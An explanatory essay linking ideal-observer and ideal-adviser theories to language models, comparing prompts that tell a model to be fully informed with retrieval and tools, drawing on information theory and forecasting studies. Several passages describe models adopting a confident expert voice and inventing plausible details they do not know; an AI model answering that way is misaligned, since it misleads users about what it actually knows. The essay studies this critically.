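# Giving a Language Model Information Instead of Telling It to Be Fully Informed

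## What is the full-information condition, and how might a language model meet it?

The full-information condition requires that a judgement about what is right, or about what is good for someone, counts only if the judge knows all the relevant non-moral facts. A non-moral fact is one that people could establish without first agreeing about values, for example that a vaccine prevents nine in ten infections or that a factory discharges lead into a river. Philosophers use the condition in two families of theory. In ideal observer theories, what is right depends on how an imagined judge, fully informed and impartial, would react. In ideal adviser theories, what is good for a particular person depends on what a fully informed version of that person would wish for them.

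The full-information condition now matters in practice for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People ask them which charity to support or whether to have an operation, and a good answer often depends on facts the model does not have. A user can tell the model to answer as if it knew everything relevant, or the user or the company that runs the model can supply the missing facts. Both methods aim at the verdict a fully informed judge would give, but only the second gives the model new facts to work with.

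### Firth's ideal observer

The best-known version of the observer theory comes from the American philosopher Roderick Firth. Firth (1951), in *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer*, an article that later writers usually date to 1952, proposed an analysis of what moral words mean. To call an act right, on this analysis, is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way under certain conditions. Richard Brandt, who defended a theory of this kind early in his career, took the reaction to be a feeling of approval. Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, list six traits of Firth's observer:

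- It is omniscient about non-moral facts.
- It is omnipercipient, meaning that it can visualize, imagine and use all of those facts at the same time.
- It is disinterested, with no particular interests of its own.
- It is dispassionate, which Firth meant literally: it has no emotions at all.
- It is consistent, so that the same case always draws the same reaction.
- In every other respect it is normal, like an average human being.

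Only omniscience and omnipercipience concern information, and they are easy to confuse. An omniscient observer knows all the facts, while omnipercipience is about how fully it has them in mind. A finance minister may know from a report that a cut in food aid will leave 40,000 people hungry, yet never picture a single household or think of the figure when the budget comes to a vote. The minister knows the fact, but Firth's observer would also hold the figure, the households and everything else that bears on the vote in mind together.

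Theorists differ over how many facts the observer needs. Kawall (2006), in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, reports that they commonly require the observer to be at least fully informed about the case, and that many require omniscience. Giubilini and Savulescu explain that Firth required omniscience because asking only for the morally relevant facts would have required a test of moral relevance. Any such test assumes some view of morality, which is what he was trying to define. The full-information condition stated above is the weaker version. It is more practical, since a person choosing a charity has no use for most of the facts in the universe, but somebody then has to decide which facts are relevant.

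The restriction to non-moral facts keeps the definition from being circular. If the observer also had to be morally wise, the definition would amount to little more than the claim that the right judgement is the one made by a judge who judges rightly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002, revised September 2026) raises this circularity and adds that stipulating a very wise observer is of little help to people who are not wise themselves, because they have no idea what such an observer would choose. The same is true of knowledge, since someone who does not know whether a drug works cannot find out by imagining a person who does.

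Critics have long worried that the observer is out of reach. Firth himself thought that any plausible account of it would be "a partial description of God". Ben-Moshe quotes this remark in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory* and objects that Firth idealized too far. Sayre-McCord (1994), in *On Why Hume's “General Point of View” Isn't Ideal–and Shouldn't Be*, raises a problem of coordination. People disagree about the actual effects of someone's character, and they will disagree in the same way when they estimate what an all-knowing observer would make of those effects, so appealing to the observer does little to settle their disagreement.

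Kawall replies that the theory supplies a standard of correctness, which need not also be a method of reasoning. He cites the philosopher Cynthia Stark, who pointed out that Firth never advised people to imitate the observer when reasoning about a particular situation. People only need to predict its verdicts reliably, much as a zoologist can predict a bat's behaviour without being able to echolocate. Their predictions improve as they learn more about the case and become aware of their own biases. Kawall concedes that in some complex situations people will lack crucial facts and judge badly.

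Kawall's reply does much to rescue the theory, and it also applies to prompts. When a user tells a model to answer as an ideal observer would, the user is treating the standard as a method, which Firth did not recommend. Looking up the facts of the case is the sort of method Kawall recommends.

### The same person, better informed

Ideal adviser theories start from the observation that people often want things that do them no good. A man reaches for a glass because he thinks that it holds water, and it holds bleach. The example comes from a post on LessWrong, a discussion forum, by the contributor crazy88 and a co-author. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, adds the opposite case, of someone who has never tasted pineapple, has no wish to, and would love it. If a person's good depends on their desires, then, it had better depend on the desires they would have if they knew more.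 Brandt, in his later work, and Peter Railton both held views of this kind, and one formula covers what they share:

*X is good for a person if that person, fully informed, would want X for their actual self.*

In Brandt's test, which he called cognitive psychotherapy, a person brings the relevant information to mind repeatedly and vividly to see which desires survive. Railton imagined an adviser who makes no errors of reasoning and is "fully and vividly informed" about the person and their circumstances. In both accounts, the vividness requirement partly fills the role of omnipercipience in Firth's list.

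The words "for their actual self" follow Railton, and the LessWrong post shows why the formula needs them. Someone who wants to see a film should look up the session times. A fully informed version of that person already knows the times and has no desire to look them up, but would still advise the uninformed person to check them. The fully informed self is an adviser, and its own wants may differ from those it would recommend.

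Sobel explains why anyone should defer to this adviser by saying that information and experience give the adviser a more accurate understanding of what each option would be like. The full-information condition is therefore hard to meet, because the adviser must know what a life or a taste is like from the inside as well as what a reference book could record. Philosophers have objected both to the condition and to the reasons for it, and some of the knowledge it requires may be impossible to write down.

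### "If we knew more, thought faster"

Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) applied the idea to artificial intelligence. He wanted to specify what a very powerful AI system should aim at without listing human values, because a list might omit one. He proposed that the system work out what humanity would want under better conditions. crazy88 quotes his definition of coherent extrapolated volition as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", followed by further improvements in character and shared upbringing. The proposal gives weight to people's extrapolated wishes only where they converge.

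Two current practices resemble the opening of the clause. Giving a model documents is similar to knowing more, and giving it more room to reason is similar to thinking faster. The first comment under the LessWrong post describes a similar procedure, which is to take a model of how a person decides, add true knowledge to it, and run it for longer. In the bleach case, the AI system would keep the man's desire for water, replace his false belief about the glass with its own true one, and conclude that he would not drink from it.

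Retrieval and reasoning only partly match Yudkowsky's proposal. A model that receives a document does not necessarily know more, because the document may be false. The extra reasoning in the proposal also starts from human wishes, while a chatbot reasons from its training and instructions. The later parts of the clause have no counterpart in retrieval or reasoning.

The LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* illustrates "knew more" with a man named Fred, who wants a diamond and chooses box A. His helper knows that the diamond is in box B, works out that Fred would choose box B if he knew this too, and concludes that Fred really wants box B. The helper can do this only because he knows where the diamond is. A helper who didn't know could still imagine, in detail, a Fred who did, but would have to guess which box that Fred would choose.

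### An adviser that gathers facts

In 2017, before today's chatbots existed, Giubilini and Savulescu imagined software that would act as an artificial moral adviser. It would bring people closer to Firth's observer by collecting and processing information that they don't have the time or capacity to handle. The paper's opening example is a person with an empty cup who cares about the environment. Acting on even this simple commitment requires knowing what the cup is made of and what happens to the contents of each bin.

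The proposed software takes in information from its surroundings, models it according to criteria the user has supplied, carries out a task, and returns a result. A restaurant app already worked this way when the user asked for somewhere cheap and close. The two philosophers proposed adding moral criteria, such as animal welfare or fair pay for staff, and having the software question users who could not state their principles outright. They also imagined it helping governments in an epidemic by gathering figures on the disease, estimating its likely spread, and advising on the most effective policy that still respected basic ethical requirements such as privacy.

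Like the observer, the adviser is dispassionate and consistent, and it is disinterested unless the user instructs it otherwise. It is not omniscient, because a working system has to select its facts, which again raises the problem of which facts are relevant. Giubilini and Savulescu let the user's principles decide. A utilitarian's adviser would look for facts about consequences for welfare, and a devout Catholic's would look for partly different ones. The advice is therefore conditional: "if these are your principles, you ought to do this". Giubilini and Savulescu would also have experts install basic moral filters, so that a user with murderous principles could not get advice to murder.

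The paper offers little evidence that software can approach full information, since it describes a proposal rather than a working adviser and assumes that the necessary information exists in a form software can use. It is useful for its division of labour, in which the user supplies the values and the software supplies the facts without having to imitate an observer who knows everything. The paper also quotes a passage from Peter Singer in which having the facts does not complete the reasoning. Someone wondering whether to eat meat, Singer writes, would want facts about animal suffering, farming methods, health and the food supply, and would then have to assess the evidence and combine it with their moral views.

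### Where a model's information sits

A language model writes its answer a small piece at a time, and at each step it draws on two sources of information. One is its weights, the numbers, usually many billions of them, that training adjusts until the model predicts its training text well. What the model has retained about anatomy or tax law is spread across these numbers, with no dependable label for where it came from or when it was true. After training, the weights don't change in ordinary use. They hold little or no information about research published after the knowledge cutoff, the date when the training data largely end.

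The other store is the context, the text that the model reads when it answers. It includes the user's question, standing instructions from the company, any documents, and what the model has written so far. When a model answers from its weights alone, without retrieval or tools, researchers call the answer closed-book, after closed-book exams.

New facts can enter a model's context from outside through retrieval or tool use. In retrieval, a search program typically compares the question with a large collection of documents outside the model and places the closest matches in its context. In tool use, the model writes a request to an outside program, such as a search engine, a calculator, a database or a simulator. Other software runs the request, and the result comes back as more text in the context. The two methods overlap when the model calls a search engine.

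Extended inference means letting a model produce more intermediate reasoning before it answers. This reasoning also enters the context, but it comes from the model. It can help the model recall a fact that a quick answer would have missed, or draw a conclusion from facts it already has. However long the model reasons, it cannot learn about an event that left no trace in its weights or context.

Finally, an idealization instruction is a prompt telling the model to answer as if it were fully informed, wise or impartial. It also adds text to the context, but that text describes a judge and contains nothing about the case to be judged. A model can easily adopt the voice of such a judge because its training text includes a lot of writing by knowledgeable people. The result is portrayed knowledge, which is text that sounds like it comes from someone who knows the facts. A model can produce it whether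 or not it has those facts.

### A donor's question

Suppose that a donor has $100,000 to give and asks a model which of two health programmes to fund. One sends nurses to visit newborn babies at home. The other hands out tablets that disinfect drinking water. Each costs $20 per child, so the gift would reach 5,000 children either way. At the model's cutoff the best studies, all of them small, suggest that the nurses prevent 4 deaths per 1,000 children and the tablets 6. Four months later a much larger trial appears, which finds that the tablets prevent only 1. (The case and its figures are invented.)

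On the old evidence, the gift would prevent 20 deaths if it went to the nurses and 30 if it went to the tablets. The new evidence lowers the estimate for the tablets to 5. If the trial is sound and the donor wants to save as many children as possible, a fully informed adviser would choose the nurses.

If the model instead has no search tool and is told to answer as a fully informed impartial observer, it still won't know about the trial, even though such an observer would. Its weights still contain the small studies, which favour the tablets, so it will probably recommend the tablets, perhaps in a more assured tone than before. Experiments are needed to determine whether role prompts of this sort ever make answers more accurate, and an instruction to be impartial might well affect how the model weighs one group of children against another. With more reasoning, the model might also notice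 that small studies often exaggerate effects and urge the donor to check for newer trials before giving. That would be sound advice, but the donor would still have to find the information.

If the donor instead pastes the trial report into the prompt, the decisive figure is in the context and nobody has to mention an observer. But the model still has to use the figure. If it summarized the report correctly and then recommended the tablets anyway, it would have failed at integration, which means combining a supplied fact with the others so that it has its proper effect on the conclusion. Integration is the part of Firth's omnipercipience with the clearest counterpart in a model. The model might also recommend the nurses but back down when the donor replies that everyone knows the tablets work. That would suggest little belief depth, which is how far a supplied fact behaves like learned knowledge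 when the model applies it, meets a challenge to it, or represents it internally. The report might also be wrong, in which case the model would have done better without it.

The contrast between the two prompts is weaker when the model can search for information, as many commercial chatbots now can. If the donor tells such a model to be fully informed, it may search for recent trials, find the report and recommend the nurses. The instruction then helps by prompting a search, which the donor could have requested directly.

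## Does telling a model that it is fully informed make it better informed?

A model told to be fully informed, but given no search tool, can draw only on its weights, the question and the instruction. The data-processing inequality, a theorem from information theory, implies that the model's answer can't contain more information about a fact than those sources do, and rewording the instruction doesn't raise that limit.

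### The information limit

The theorem is about mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. Its unit is the bit, and one bit is enough to answer a yes/no question whose two answers were equally likely. A thermometer carries information about the weather because it would have shown a different number on a colder day. Weights carry information about a fact in the same sense, so if the fact could have been different without any change in the weights, they carry no information about it.

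Let F be the fact, W the weights, Q the question, A the answer, and S an instruction whose author does not know F. The model computes A from W, Q and S, together with the random draws that the software uses to choose among likely words. Neither the instruction nor the random draws depend on F, so once the question is fixed, F can affect the answer only through the weights. It follows that:

*I(A; F | Q, S) ≤ I(W; F | Q)*

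The left side is the information the answer carries about the fact, given the question and the instruction. The right side is the information in the weights, given the question. The instruction, S, does not appear on the right, so rewriting it cannot raise the maximum.

*Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017), an introduction to the subject, proves the inequality from the chain rule, under which the total information from two sources is the same whichever we count first. If we count the weights first, the answer adds nothing, because it is produced from the weights and some random draws. The total is therefore just the information in the weights. If we count the answer first, the weights add zero or more to reach the same total, so the answer cannot carry more information than the weights do. The introduction draws the practical lesson that "no amount of processing is a substitute for having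 sufficient, salient data."

Suppose that after the model's cutoff, a hospital tosses a coin to decide which of two wards will try a new drug. Someone asks the model whether the north ward got it, and the model answers yes with probability p. Half of its yes answers and half of its no answers will be right, so its accuracy is p/2 + (1 − p)/2, which is 50% for any p. Accuracy therefore stays at 50% even if an instruction to answer as an omniscient observer changes p.

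Now add a staff memo that names the right ward nine times in ten, whichever ward it was. A model that follows the memo will be right 90% of the time, and no other way of using the memo does better. Before anyone reads the memo, the uncertainty is one bit. Afterwards it is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits, so the memo supplies about 0.53 bits. In general, a document D raises the ceiling to:

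*I(W, D; F | Q) = I(W; F | Q) + I(D; F | W, Q)*

The last term is the information the document adds to what is already in the weights. It is zero if the document only repeats a fact the weights already hold in full.

The argument depends on the writer of the instruction not knowing the fact. Someone can write "You are an experienced oncologist" without knowing which ward got the drug. But "You are an oncologist who knows that the north ward got the drug" supplies that fact, as a document would, so the argument doesn't apply to it.

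*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) applies the same theorem to language models in general. Majumdar defines a task's reliability ceiling as the share of the uncertainty about the correct output that the input can resolve. In the hospital case, the ceiling is 0 without the memo and 0.53 with it. He divides the shortfall into a resolvable gap, which retrieval, tools or a fuller prompt can close, and a subjective gap, which remains because the correct output depends on the reader's taste or culture. His bound counts only the information in the input, while the version above also counts the information stored in the weights, because a user who asks for a fully informed answer hopes to draw on it.

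### Drawing out what the model has stored

The inequality sets a maximum, and a model can fall well short of it. For example, a model could store the result of the coin toss but always give the wrong answer. Its answers would carry a full bit of information, since anyone who noticed the pattern could reverse them, but its accuracy would be zero. The instruction "reverse your first answer" would raise its accuracy to 100% without adding any information about the toss. Telling a model that it is fully informed might have a similar but smaller effect, by getting it to use facts that it has stored but doesn't use when asked a plain question.

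Information theorists allow for this. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of an encrypted text, which contains the same information as the plain text in the sense of the inequality. A human reader can use only the plain text, so decryption increases the usable information. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) also accepts that extra computation can improve access to information without raising the overall ceiling.

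Models do leave a lot of what they know unused. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article's text up to the fact and had it complete the sentence or answer a question. To check whether it could recall the fact, they asked four questions without the article, two in the direction of the original sentence and two in reverse. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both since superseded, had stored 95 to 98% of the facts but failed to recall a quarter to a third when they had to answer immediately.

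The two tests somewhat exaggerate the gap between storage and recall, because a model passed the storage test if it succeeded at either of two tasks but had to get all four questions right to pass the recall test. Stricter marking alone would not explain why the gap is wider for facts from less visited articles. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most visited articles and 94.5% of those from the least visited. It recalled 84.6% of the stored facts from the most visited articles, but only 63.3% of those from the least visited.

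A model might therefore have stored knowledge for an instruction to draw out, but the same experiments give little reason to think that rewording a prompt will do it. Calderon and colleagues compared questions that stayed close to Wikipedia's wording with more natural versions, and found no significant difference in any of 104 statistical tests. Reasoning before answering did help the reasoning-trained models, which recovered 40 to 65% of the stored facts they could not recall directly. Models could also often pick out the answer to a reverse question from a list when they could not produce it.

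Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, found that an even smaller cue works. They gave models the first token (a word or part of a word) of the correct answer. A model that had failed to name the host city of the 1900 Olympics would get something like "P" and might go on to write "Paris". Across 16 open models, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on English questions whose answers had at least two tokens. A random token made every model less accurate. The nearest thing in the experiment to an idealization instruction was a generic opening with no information about the answer, which made no difference in a check on Llama 3.1.

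A model could guess "Paris" from "P" without having stored the fact, so Sok and colleagues ran a control. They gave four models a correct first token and an incorrect one for the same question, such as "P" for Paris and "L" for London, choosing pairs the model had considered about equally likely. The models continued the correct start more confidently in 60 to 67% of cases, where chance would give 50%, which suggests they had stored something about the answer. But without the answer key, the models rarely found the right start. When the researchers had Llama 3.1 8B try 36 possible first characters, it usually preferred its own wrong start. Sok and colleagues conclude that choosing well will take evidence from outside the model, such as from retrieval.

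Some stored knowledge is even harder to reach. *Inside-Out* (2025) describes models that ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate but failed to produce it in 1,000 attempts. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports that training a model by rewarding its rare correct answers makes its recall more reliable without adding new facts. This training changes the model's weights, which a prompt cannot do.

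### Experiments with role prompts

The closest large experiments gave models ordinary roles, such as lawyer or mathematician. *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2023, revised 2024) tested 162 roles on 2,410 questions from MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions on subjects from law to physics. It used nine open models, all now old, from four families. Some prompts told the model who it was ("You are a lawyer"), others told it whom it was talking to, and a control prompt contained only the question.

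Most of the 162 roles made no significant difference to accuracy compared with the control, some lowered it, and none significantly raised it. Roles that matched the subject, such as a lawyer for law questions, scored 0.4 percentage points higher than mismatched roles. Larger models did not benefit more. More roles harmed Llama 3 70B than the smaller Llama 3 model, and Qwen 2.5 was insensitive to all the roles at both 7 and 72 billion parameters.

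Zheng and colleagues found that accuracy rose considerably when they picked the best role for each question separately, which seems to give the drawing-out reply more support. But they needed the answer key to pick those roles, and anyone who uses the answer key to choose an instruction already has access to the fact. Random guessing would also almost certainly produce at least one right answer in 162 tries at a four-option question. When the researchers tried to choose roles automatically, most methods did little better than picking a role at random.

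*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) found a clearer loss. It tested 12 personas at three lengths, from a bare "You are a mathematician" to a full paragraph. The long mathematician persona resembles an idealization instruction because it describes someone who checks every calculation and values accuracy above all. In the main comparison, MMLU accuracy fell from 71.6% with no persona to 68.0% with the shortest version and 66.3% with the longest.

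They also tested five models separately, with these results on MMLU:

| Model | No added persona | Persona matched to subject | Average over all 12 personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 71.7% | 69.0% | 66.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 59.8% | 58.4% | 58.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.4% | 46.3% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 53.1% | 50.5% | 49.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 52.6% | 34.4% | 35.1% |

The matched persona lowered accuracy in all five, but the largest drops probably overstate how much knowledge was lost. On the social science questions, Llama's accuracy fell from 77.3% to 21.8%. A model that merely failed to recall the facts should still score about 25% by guessing, so the prompt probably interfered with how Llama chose among the four letters. The persona for those questions was also a generic helpful assistant, because the researchers had not written a social scientist persona. The drops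 of one to three points in Qwen 2.5, Mistral and R1-Distill-Llama are a better guide to the loss of knowledge. Hu and colleagues suggest, as a possible explanation, that a persona pushes the model towards following instructions at the expense of recall.

The same personas improved performance on other tasks. A safety-monitor persona raised the model's refusal rate on a set of jailbreak prompts, which try to get a model to ignore its safety training, from 53.2% to 70.9%. Expert personas also raised scores for writing and for following a requested format. Such instructions can tell a model how to behave, and a model needs no new facts about the world to refuse a request or format an email properly.

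Prompts that don't contain the answer can sometimes raise factual accuracy too. Llama 3.1 8B scored 68.4% on MMLU with its default system prompt, the standing text that precedes a conversation, and 64.0% with an empty one. In *Who's Asking?* (2025), almost all of the models answered biomedical questions more accurately when the prompt described an asker whose background fitted the subject. When the background didn't fit, models lost up to 55% of their original accuracy. Zheng and colleagues found that describing the listener worked slightly better than assigning the model a role. These results support a modest form of the drawing-out reply, in which wording affects how much of its stored knowledge a model uses. They don't show that telling a model to be an expert is a good way to draw out more of that knowledge.

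Extending these findings to ideal observers takes some inference. An instruction to answer as an economist might at least steer a model towards the many works by economists in its training data. That data contains nothing written by an omniscient observer, only the work of people imagining one. An ideal-observer prompt therefore seems less likely than an expert role to improve recall, although a direct test could show otherwise. Hu and colleagues also worked mainly with models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, so the size of the effect in today's leading models is uncertain.

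### Confident answers without facts

An idealization instruction can also do harm by making a model sound sure of things it has no information about. A model produces text that fits its context, and "I don't know" fits badly in a context that describes a speaker who knows everything. When the weights don't contain a fact, the model may instead invent a plausible detail, such as the name of a ward or the date of a trial. This portrayed knowledge is especially misleading because the detail makes the answer look better supported.

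MMLU is poorly suited to detecting this harm because the model must choose one of four options and cannot decline to answer. Hu and colleagues give an example from an open-ended test, in which they asked Mistral 7B for the probability that two dice total at least 3. With no persona, the model correctly answered 35/36, since only a double one totals less than 3. With the mathematician persona, it stated that nine outcomes do. One example cannot show how common such errors are, and this one is a calculation error rather than an invented fact.

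Their scores for science answers show that style can improve without accuracy improving. Another language model graded the answers out of ten, and the science persona raised the grade in four of the five models, by between 0.07 and 0.60 points, but accuracy on MMLU's science questions rose in none of them. The gains in grade are uncertain because the open-ended test has only ten science questions, but Hu and colleagues attribute this kind of improvement to a more structured format that suits the grader. A donor or patient could also mistake a better-structured answer for a more accurate one.

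The first-token experiment is indirect evidence of how models invent details. When Sok and colleagues supplied an incorrect first token, the four models abandoned their original answer on 63 to 89% of the questions. The new answer was almost never correct, but it was usually of the right type, such as another city when the question asked for one. An idealization instruction does not dictate the first token, so its effect may be much weaker. But if the instruction leads a model to begin with an assertion instead of expressing doubt, the model may complete that assertion just as fluently.

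In the hospital case, false confidence worsens the model's score. The Brier score, a common measure for forecasts, is the squared difference between the probability the model gave an outcome and 1 if the outcome happened or 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. A model that reports a 50% chance for the north ward scores 0.25. If the instruction makes it claim to be 95% sure of whichever ward it names, it will still be right half the time, scoring 0.0025 when it is right and 0.9025 when it is wrong, for an average of about 0.45. A forecasting prompt that made the model more confident without giving it new information would have the same effect. Someone who reads "95%" is also less likely to ring the hospital and ask.

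## How much do search and tools add to what a model gets right?

Forecasting offers the best comparison of information with instructions, because researchers have tested both search and prompts on questions about future events and scored the answers the same way. In those tests, search has usually improved accuracy, while new prompts rarely have. The size of the improvement from search depends on the quality of the search, and added news sometimes makes a model's forecasts less accurate. Models are also bad at recognizing when they need to search.

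### How a retrieval system works

Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, built an early retrieval system for forecasting. Given a question about who will win an election, it works like this:

1. A language model writes search queries. Some are direct, such as a search for polls. For others, the model splits the question into smaller ones, which lead it to look up campaign finances or the state of the economy.
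2. Two news services return articles that match the queries.
3. A cheaper model reads the title and first 250 words of each article and rates its relevance, and the system drops articles with low ratings.
4. The cheaper model summarizes the remaining articles, keeping the details that bear on the question.
5. The system ranks the summaries by relevance and places the top 15 in the context of the forecasting model, which lists reasons for and against the event, weighs them and gives a probability.

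A decisive fact can be lost at any of these stages. If the donor's model from the first section worked this way, the trial's key figure might be in a table far beyond the 250th word, and the filter could discard the report without processing that table.

This system writes all its queries before it reads anything. In adaptive search, also called agentic search, the model reads the first results and then decides what to look for next. The donor's model might see a passing mention of a new trial, search for the trial by name, and open the full report. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes an adaptive system from the investment firm Bridgewater. Several copies of a model research the same question independently. A supervising model then compares their reasoning, finds where they disagree, and runs more searches to settle the disagreements.

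### What calculators and other tools add

A database can return a record that no article mentions, such as how many doses a particular clinic has in stock today. By running code, a model can count or compare thousands of such records without reading each one. A simulator works out what follows from a set of assumptions, such as how many people an epidemic would infect if schools closed for a month, so its result can be no better than those assumptions.

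A calculator adds no information in the sense of the data-processing inequality, because a question like "What is 48,217 × 9,036?" already determines its answer. It helps by doing a computation that the model can't do reliably, much as decryption makes an encrypted text readable.

Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, gave seven models a calculator for three sets of arithmetic problems. On bare multiplication problems, successful use of the calculator usually eliminated the errors. On word problems with large numbers, it corrected some answers but made others wrong, because the model still had to work out which calculation to make and how to use the result. With no limit on calls, the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, used the calculator on 97% of the word problems and solved 2% of them. When the researchers capped its calls at 20% of the problems, it solved 14%.

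### Prompts and search in forecasting

Forecasting studies usually report the Brier score from the hospital case, averaged over all their questions. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) used this score to compare 37 prompts with a plain request for a probability. Four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered 100 questions that resolved in December 2024, after the models' cutoffs. With so many comparisons, one or two prompts would probably look helpful by luck, so the researchers corrected for the number of tests. In the main analysis, no prompt improved accuracy, and two worsened the score by about 0.03. One of those two asked for Bayesian reasoning, in which a forecaster starts from an initial probability and updates it on the evidence.

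A second round tested 18 longer prompts on six models, including the reasoning models o1 and o1-mini. Again none helped, and one written by superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, made forecasts worse. A simpler analysis of the first round did find three small gains, of 0.015 to 0.019, two of them from prompts asking how often similar events happen. The second round combined the promising prompts, but no gain was statistically significant after the correction.

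Of these prompts, the one most like an idealization instruction told the model to act as a superforecaster. With the short version of this prompt, forecasts were an average of 17 percentage points away from 50%, compared with 13 for the plain request, but the estimated effect on the Brier score, a measure of accuracy, was only 0.001.

Halawi and colleagues provide a more direct comparison because they varied both the prompt and the information while using the same model and the same 914 questions. A 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 0.208 with a basic prompt and no articles. It scored 0.206 with a reasoning prompt chosen from 15 candidates and still no articles, a difference well within the margin of error. Adding the articles lowered the score to 0.186, and further training on successful forecasts lowered it to 0.179. The combined forecasts of human participants scored 0.149.

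The larger prompt and search studies used different questions and models, so comparing scores between them would not measure the advantage of search. Alur and colleagues found that the kind of search mattered a great deal. On a set of 498 questions, their system scored 0.123 without search, where lower is better. With the weakest search, which sent three prewritten queries to the poorer of two search providers, it scored 0.122, practically no improvement. With adaptive search and the better provider, it scored 0.114. Some earlier studies had found no benefit from search, and Alur and colleagues attribute this partly to simple search methods.

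Search made a larger difference on 76 questions from prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the price serves as a forecast. The score was 0.116 without search and 0.085 with the best search (lower is better). Giving the model the market price instead of letting it search brought the score to 0.103, about 42% of the improvement from search. The price alone helped this much because it reflected a lot of news that traders had already read, so supplying the relevant information doesn't always require many documents.

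In August 2025, the same researchers tested the system on markets that were still open. On the 64 that closed by 26 August, it scored 0.100 with search and 0.361 without. The score without search is considerably worse than the system would have got by saying 50% every time. The sample is small, and all of these questions resolved within days, when current news matters most, so search probably helped more than it would on slower-moving questions.

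Some of the system's accuracy came from adjusting its confidence. The models tended to hedge, so Alur and colleagues applied a formula that pushes forecasts away from 50%, turning a 70% forecast into about 81%. This improved the score on the 498 questions from 0.114 to 0.108 without new information, which suggests that more confidence can help a forecaster who has been too cautious about good evidence. A supervising model that only read and combined the separate forecasts scored 0.117, worse than the 0.114 from simply averaging them. A supervisor that ran new searches to resolve disagreements did better than the average, scoring 0.1125.

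The models in these studies are now old, but newer ones benefit too. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, tested eight recent models on 287 questions dated 1 July 2026. One asked whether Britain's economic growth in the second quarter would exceed the 0.6% first published for the previous quarter. With retrieval, a model could search an archive of about 20 million captured news pages and a screened version of the live web. Wang and colleagues report a different index, which converts to these Brier scores:

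| Model | Without tools | With archive and web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.209 | 0.173 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.214 | 0.176 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.216 | 0.180 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.202 | 0.181 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.236 | 0.183 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.219 | 0.192 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.227 | 0.205 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.247 | 0.233 |

Every model forecast better with search and tools. The size of the gain had little to do with how well the model forecast without them and was more closely related to how many pages it read. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash read the most and gained the most. Claude Opus 5.5, the most accurate model without tools, read less than one page per question and gained much less. This suggests that a model benefits little from access to information if it hardly reads any, though a comparison of only eight models doesn't prove that Claude would have gained more by reading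 more.

Without retrieval, every model did worse than the market on 54 questions that matched prediction markets. With retrieval, six models came close to the market's accuracy or slightly exceeded it. Even the best overall score in the table represents only about 31% less error than always answering 50%. Search can find what people knew on 1 July, but nobody knew the outcomes yet.

### When news makes forecasts worse

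More information can also lower accuracy. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, gave four models 150 questions, first without news and then with up to ten news snippets per question. Overall, accuracy rose from 63% to 66% for GPT-5 but fell by two to four points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.1, differences of only three to six questions. The changes on individual subjects were larger. GPT-4.1 rose from 40% to 68% on finance, while DeepSeek-R1 fell from 68% to 40% on entertainment, though each subject had only 25 questions.

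The study's Brier scores are harder to trust. GPT-4.1 answered 88% of the geopolitical questions correctly without news but had a Brier score of 0.40. If its probabilities had agreed with its yes or no answers, its score would have been at most 0.88 × 0.25 + 0.12 × 1, or 0.34. The study may have scored some models' confidence in a "no" as the probability of a "yes".

Karkar and Chopra's examples show how true reports can still mislead a model:

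- **Recency.** Asked whether the S&P 500 share index would be above 6,050 on 13 June, a model correctly answered no. After reading excited reports that the index was approaching 6,000, it changed its answer to yes.
- **Rumour.** A model correctly doubted that American tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June. Headlines saying that an increase was likely changed its mind, although the question required the tariffs to take effect.
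- **Shifted definitions.** A question asked whether applications for MATS would open in March. Without news, the model took MATS to be an academic programme and was right. The search returned articles about the Mid-America Trucking Show, and the model answered the wrong question.

The snippets all came from a single search that used the question's wording. An adaptive system could have noticed that the snippets were about trucks and searched again for the academic programme, though a model that can search again might not do so.

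Wang and colleagues found similar errors with adaptive search and newer models. With retrieval, the models' average forecast went from worse than a 50% guess to better on 41 questions, and from better to worse on 11. Several models trusted a launch date from social media over a newer official statement. For a question about a film's opening takings, the search returned published forecasts that were all too high. Retrieval made the models more accurate overall, but a reader can't tell from that average whether it made a particular answer worse.

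### How a back-test can leak the outcome

Many forecasting studies use back-tests, which ask about events that have already happened and try to limit the model to what people knew beforehand. Researchers get results immediately, but if the model sees the outcome, search can seem to help much more than it does.

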